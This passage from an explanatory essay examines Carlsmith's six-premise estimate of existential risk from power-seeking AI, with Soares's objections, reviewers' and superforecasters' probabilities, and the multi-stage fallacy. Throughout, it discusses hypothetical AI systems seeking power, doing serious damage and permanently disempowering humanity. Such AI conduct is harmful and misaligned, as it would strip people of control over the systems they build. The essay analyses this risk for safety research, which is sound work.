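If coherence theorems never showed that capable systems must have goals, an estimate of AI risk that relied on them was too high from the start. Correcting the estimate doesn't make AI any safer. The reduction also isn't a weakness of the economic argument, because the error was in the original estimate.

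### What kind of agents get built

The argument could lose more probability at its later premises. Economic demand might produce agents with bounded goals, which they pursue by ordinary means within a limited time and setting. Many such agents could exist without any of them attempting something as large as a takeover.

Suppose a reader who expects this lowers premise 4 from 65% to 45%, because fewer agents would do serious damage by seeking power. The reader also lowers premise 5 from 40% to 25%, because the damage would less often grow into permanent human disempowerment. The total is then

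0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.45 × 0.25 × 0.95 ≈ 0.022, or about 2.2%.

The 45% and 25% figures are only illustrative. Nobody has measured how much safer bounded agents would be, and another reader might reasonably make a smaller change or none.

The kind of agent people build affects the total more than whether they build agents at all. Carlsmith already gave premise 2 a probability of 80%, so raising it to 100% would increase the total by only a quarter. The kind of agent affects at least two later premises, and the reductions multiply. To bring the total down to 2.2% by changing premise 2 alone, a reader would have to lower it from 80% to about 35%. If the reader who expects bounded agents became certain that people would build them, the total would rise only to 2.8%.

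Premise 3 could fall too, if short-term goals make an agent easier to keep safe.

The two effects can also be combined. Suppose the total is 6.4% if the coherence argument succeeds, because people are then certain to build agents and Carlsmith's later figures apply, and 2.2% if the argument fails. A reader who gives the argument a 50% chance of success gets 4.3%, and one who gives it a 10% chance gets 2.6%. When the argument affected premise 2 alone, the same drop in confidence lowered the total only from 5.8% to 5.3%.

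Applying this reduction automatically to Carlsmith's estimate would be wrong, because his figures for premises 4 and 5 are already about planners in his own, weaker sense. His 35% doubt about premise 4 also comes partly from the possibility that the systems have limited capabilities and short time horizons. Lowering the figures further makes sense only for a reader who thinks he gave this possibility too little weight. He may have, since he told Soares that assumptions from the older picture of rational agents were probably "sneaking in at various points".

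Soares doubts that much useful work can come from agents that are too limited to be dangerous. His example is an AI that helps to design a protein factory. If its developers train a model to predict the position of every atom in an enzyme and score it on average error, training will mostly improve its predictions for atoms in the middle of the enzyme, because most of the atoms are there. But the engineers care mainly about a few atoms at the site where the enzyme reacts. Soares argues that to produce a working design, an AI has to concentrate on whatever affects the result, and he would already call that planning in pursuit of an objective.

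Carlsmith was sympathetic, but asked whether this kind of planning would lead an AI to seek power. He imagined one system that proposes designs and a second that predicts whether they will work. The first might aim only to get a high rating for the design it is currently producing. People would build some of its designs, so it would affect the world, but it wouldn't have chosen those designs to help it take over. Soares replied that a system able to produce working plans is at least close to dangerous, and that making sure it has only such a short-term goal is the hard part of the problem.

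Carlsmith's question seems to be the right one. An AI can focus on the atoms that matter without considering what it could do with more power. But his example assumes that developers can give the system the narrow goal they want, and the economic argument doesn't guarantee that they can.

### If the first two premises were certain

A reader in 2026 might want to treat the first two premises as settled, because companies are selling agents that can do long tasks. Setting both premises to 100% and keeping Carlsmith's other figures gives

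0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.099, or about 9.9%.

This mechanical calculation is not a current estimate, because it assumes that the arrival of capable agents doesn't change the probability of the later premises. Early arrival could make those premises more likely, because researchers would have had less time to make the agents safe. When Carlsmith asked Soares about AGI that arrived after 2070, Soares gave humanity much better odds. But years of experience with real agents could show that developers can control them better than Carlsmith expected.

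Companies can also sell useful agents that fall short of his definition of an APS system, so sales don't settle premise 1.

The calculation helps explain his 2022 revision. Even complete certainty about premises 1 and 2 would leave the total just below 10%. To go above 10%, he must have raised his probability for at least one of the later premises, or given more weight to catastrophes that don't fit the six premises. He had told Soares that he was thinking of revising premise 5, because a world that had already suffered a trillion dollars of damage from AI might be more likely to lose control completely. Doubling the probability of that premise from 40% to 80% would by itself have brought the total to 10.3%.

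### Where reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked for reviews of Carlsmith's report and published twelve of them, including those by Garfinkel, Kokotajlo, Soares and Thorstad. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment also collected estimates from 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events.

The table starts with their overall estimate and the probability of strong incentives. The other columns give the probabilities that APS systems are feasible by 2070, that safe ones are much harder to build, that power-seeking does serious damage, that humanity loses power, and that this loss is an existential catastrophe. The superforecasters' figures are medians.

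| Reviewer | Overall | Incentives | Feasible | Harder to make safe | Serious damage | Loss of power | Catastrophe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nate Soares | over 77% | 100% | 85% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 65% | 90% | 77% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| Eli Lifland | 30% | 90% | 65% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% |
| Ben Levinstein | 12% | 65% | 75% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% |
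| Neel Nanda | 9% | 50% | 65% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 5% | 80% | 65% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% |
| Christian Tarsney | 3.5% | 80% | 55% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| David Wallace | 2% | 80% | 10% | 30% | 95% | 75% | not given |
| Anonymous software engineer | 2% | 50% | 90% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% |
| Superforecasters (2023) | 1% | 90% | 80% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 80% | 25% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% |
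| Ben Garfinkel | 0.4% | 80% | 30% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | under 0.001% | 50% | over 99% | not given | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% |
| David Thorstad | 0.00002% | 20% | 75% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% |

The overall figures don't always equal the product of the other columns, because some people estimated the conclusion separately. The anonymous computer scientist may also have misunderstood the last premise.

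The median of the twelve reviewers' figures for incentives is 80%, the same as Carlsmith's. Only Thorstad put the probability of strong incentives below 50%. If he were certain of them, his overall estimate would be five times as high, but still only about one in a million. He mostly doubts that safe systems are much harder to build and that humanity would permanently lose power.

Garfinkel and Kokotajlo gave similar figures for incentives, 80% and 90%, but Kokotajlo's overall estimate is more than 150 times Garfinkel's. The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith about incentives, but their overall estimate was lower because they thought AI was very unlikely to disempower humanity. In answers to separate questions, they gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070.

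The table shows the opinions of a small group, most of whom aren't experts on what customers will buy, so their agreement is weak evidence that premise 2 is true. The agreement is better evidence that they disagree mainly about the other premises. Convincing everyone of the economic argument would do little to bring their estimates together.

Carlsmith moved his estimates only somewhat towards those of the superforecasters. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he wasn't sure how well their skill carries over to questions about the distant future. He also thought the last premise was partly an ethical question, where a forecaster's record is less relevant.

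Soares reached his 77% with a shorter version of the argument. He gave 85% to APS systems being feasible by 2070, 95% to safe ones being much harder to build than dangerous ones, and 95% to the dangerous ones causing an existential catastrophe. He thinks that if humanity survives, it will probably be because it had more time than he expects.

Soares thinks people will fail to make AI safe if the work takes longer than the time between the first team building a sufficiently capable system and somebody deploying one, even if the work isn't extraordinarily difficult. He also doubts that an accident would give people a useful warning, because he thinks few systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to kill everyone. He thinks society would probably waste such a warning anyway, and points to the coronavirus pandemic, which he calls a 10 trillion dollar warning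 about biological risks.

Carlsmith replied that much smaller nuclear accidents, such as Three Mile Island, had produced strong reactions. If an AI crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people, he would expect research bans and intense international cooperation. Soares conceded that such a disaster might be enough, but thought an AI was unlikely to do that much harm and then stop.

The pauses at OpenAI in 2026 fit Carlsmith's view slightly better, since the company held back training after an incident far smaller than any of these. But a temporary pause by one company falls far short of the response either writer was discussing.

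Soares assigned probabilities to all six premises, including 100% to incentives, and got an overall probability of about 69%, roughly 13 times Carlsmith's. Their disagreement about incentives accounts for a factor of only 1.25 of that difference.

### The objection to multiplying premises

Soares also objects to the method of multiplying the probabilities of several premises, which critics call the multi-stage fallacy. People like to look reasonably uncertain, so they avoid probabilities close to 100%. If they give each premise about 50%, three premises yield 12.5% and six yield about 1.6%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% falls between these two numbers, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects how many steps Carlsmith chose.

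Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one assumes that the earlier premises are true. This is hard to do properly because the premises are correlated. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In a careless world, each of two premises has a 90% chance of being true, and in a careful world, each has a 10% chance. Each premise then has a 50% chance on average, so ignoring the correlation gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. The correct answer is 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 41%. If the first premise is true, the world is probably a careless one, which raises the chance of the second to 82%. With six such premises, ignoring the correlation gives 1.6% instead of about 27%.

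Some of the figures in the table support Soares. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to about 44%, but his overall estimate is 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to about 0.2%, while their median estimate for the whole argument was 1%. Part of the superforecasters' gap could arise because the product of the medians needn't equal the median of people's individual products.

Carlsmith acknowledged the danger in his report. He also warned that using fewer steps can hide how many things have to happen, and repeated the point in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*. His example of a prediction with many parts, from the exchange with Soares, is that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, shortly after winning the lottery. Being able to state this as one premise is no reason to give it a high probability.

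He agreed that a good argument should identify whatever connects its premises, such as general incompetence in how the world responds to AI. But he thought some important uncertainties were largely independent. For example, how hard it is to make AI safe has little to do with when capable AI arrives.

Carlsmith restated the argument as a case for survival, in which humanity survives if any one of the premises fails. A cautious person who gives each failure a 50% chance will then find survival almost certain. Soares was not satisfied with this version and suggested an alternative in which humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research community that takes the problem seriously and is competent to handle it. Giving these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares didn't endorse these figures, but used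 them to show that caution can make survival look unlikely too. Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive even if not all three conditions hold, for instance if it has less than 20 years but gets lucky.

Lifland objected that a disaster may require only one developer to release a dangerous system, whereas lasting safety requires every developer to avoid doing so. If 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of releasing one, the chance that at least one does so is 64%. Lifland thought people asked about the steps to disaster would tend to forget this and choose probabilities that were too low. Carlsmith agreed that the need to restrain every developer deserved more attention. But he didn't want to estimate the overall chance of a good future, because that would bring in many other problems, such as people misusing AI that does what they ask.

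Carlsmith also accepts that his product is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI before 2070, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, somebody might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. In the report he guessed that such cases would add a percentage point or two. He later told Soares that he didn't think the main ones made up close to half of the risk.

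His three-premise version leaves out incentives. It multiplies the 65% chance that APS systems are feasible by a 35% chance that safe ones are much harder to build and a 20% chance that the dangerous ones then cause an existential catastrophe. The product is about 4.6%, close to the original 5.1%. He used 35% instead of 40% for the second step because, without strong incentives, fewer dangerous systems would look attractive enough to deploy. This suggests that the premise about incentives didn't lower his estimate much, though he admitted that he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises when he chose the new figures.
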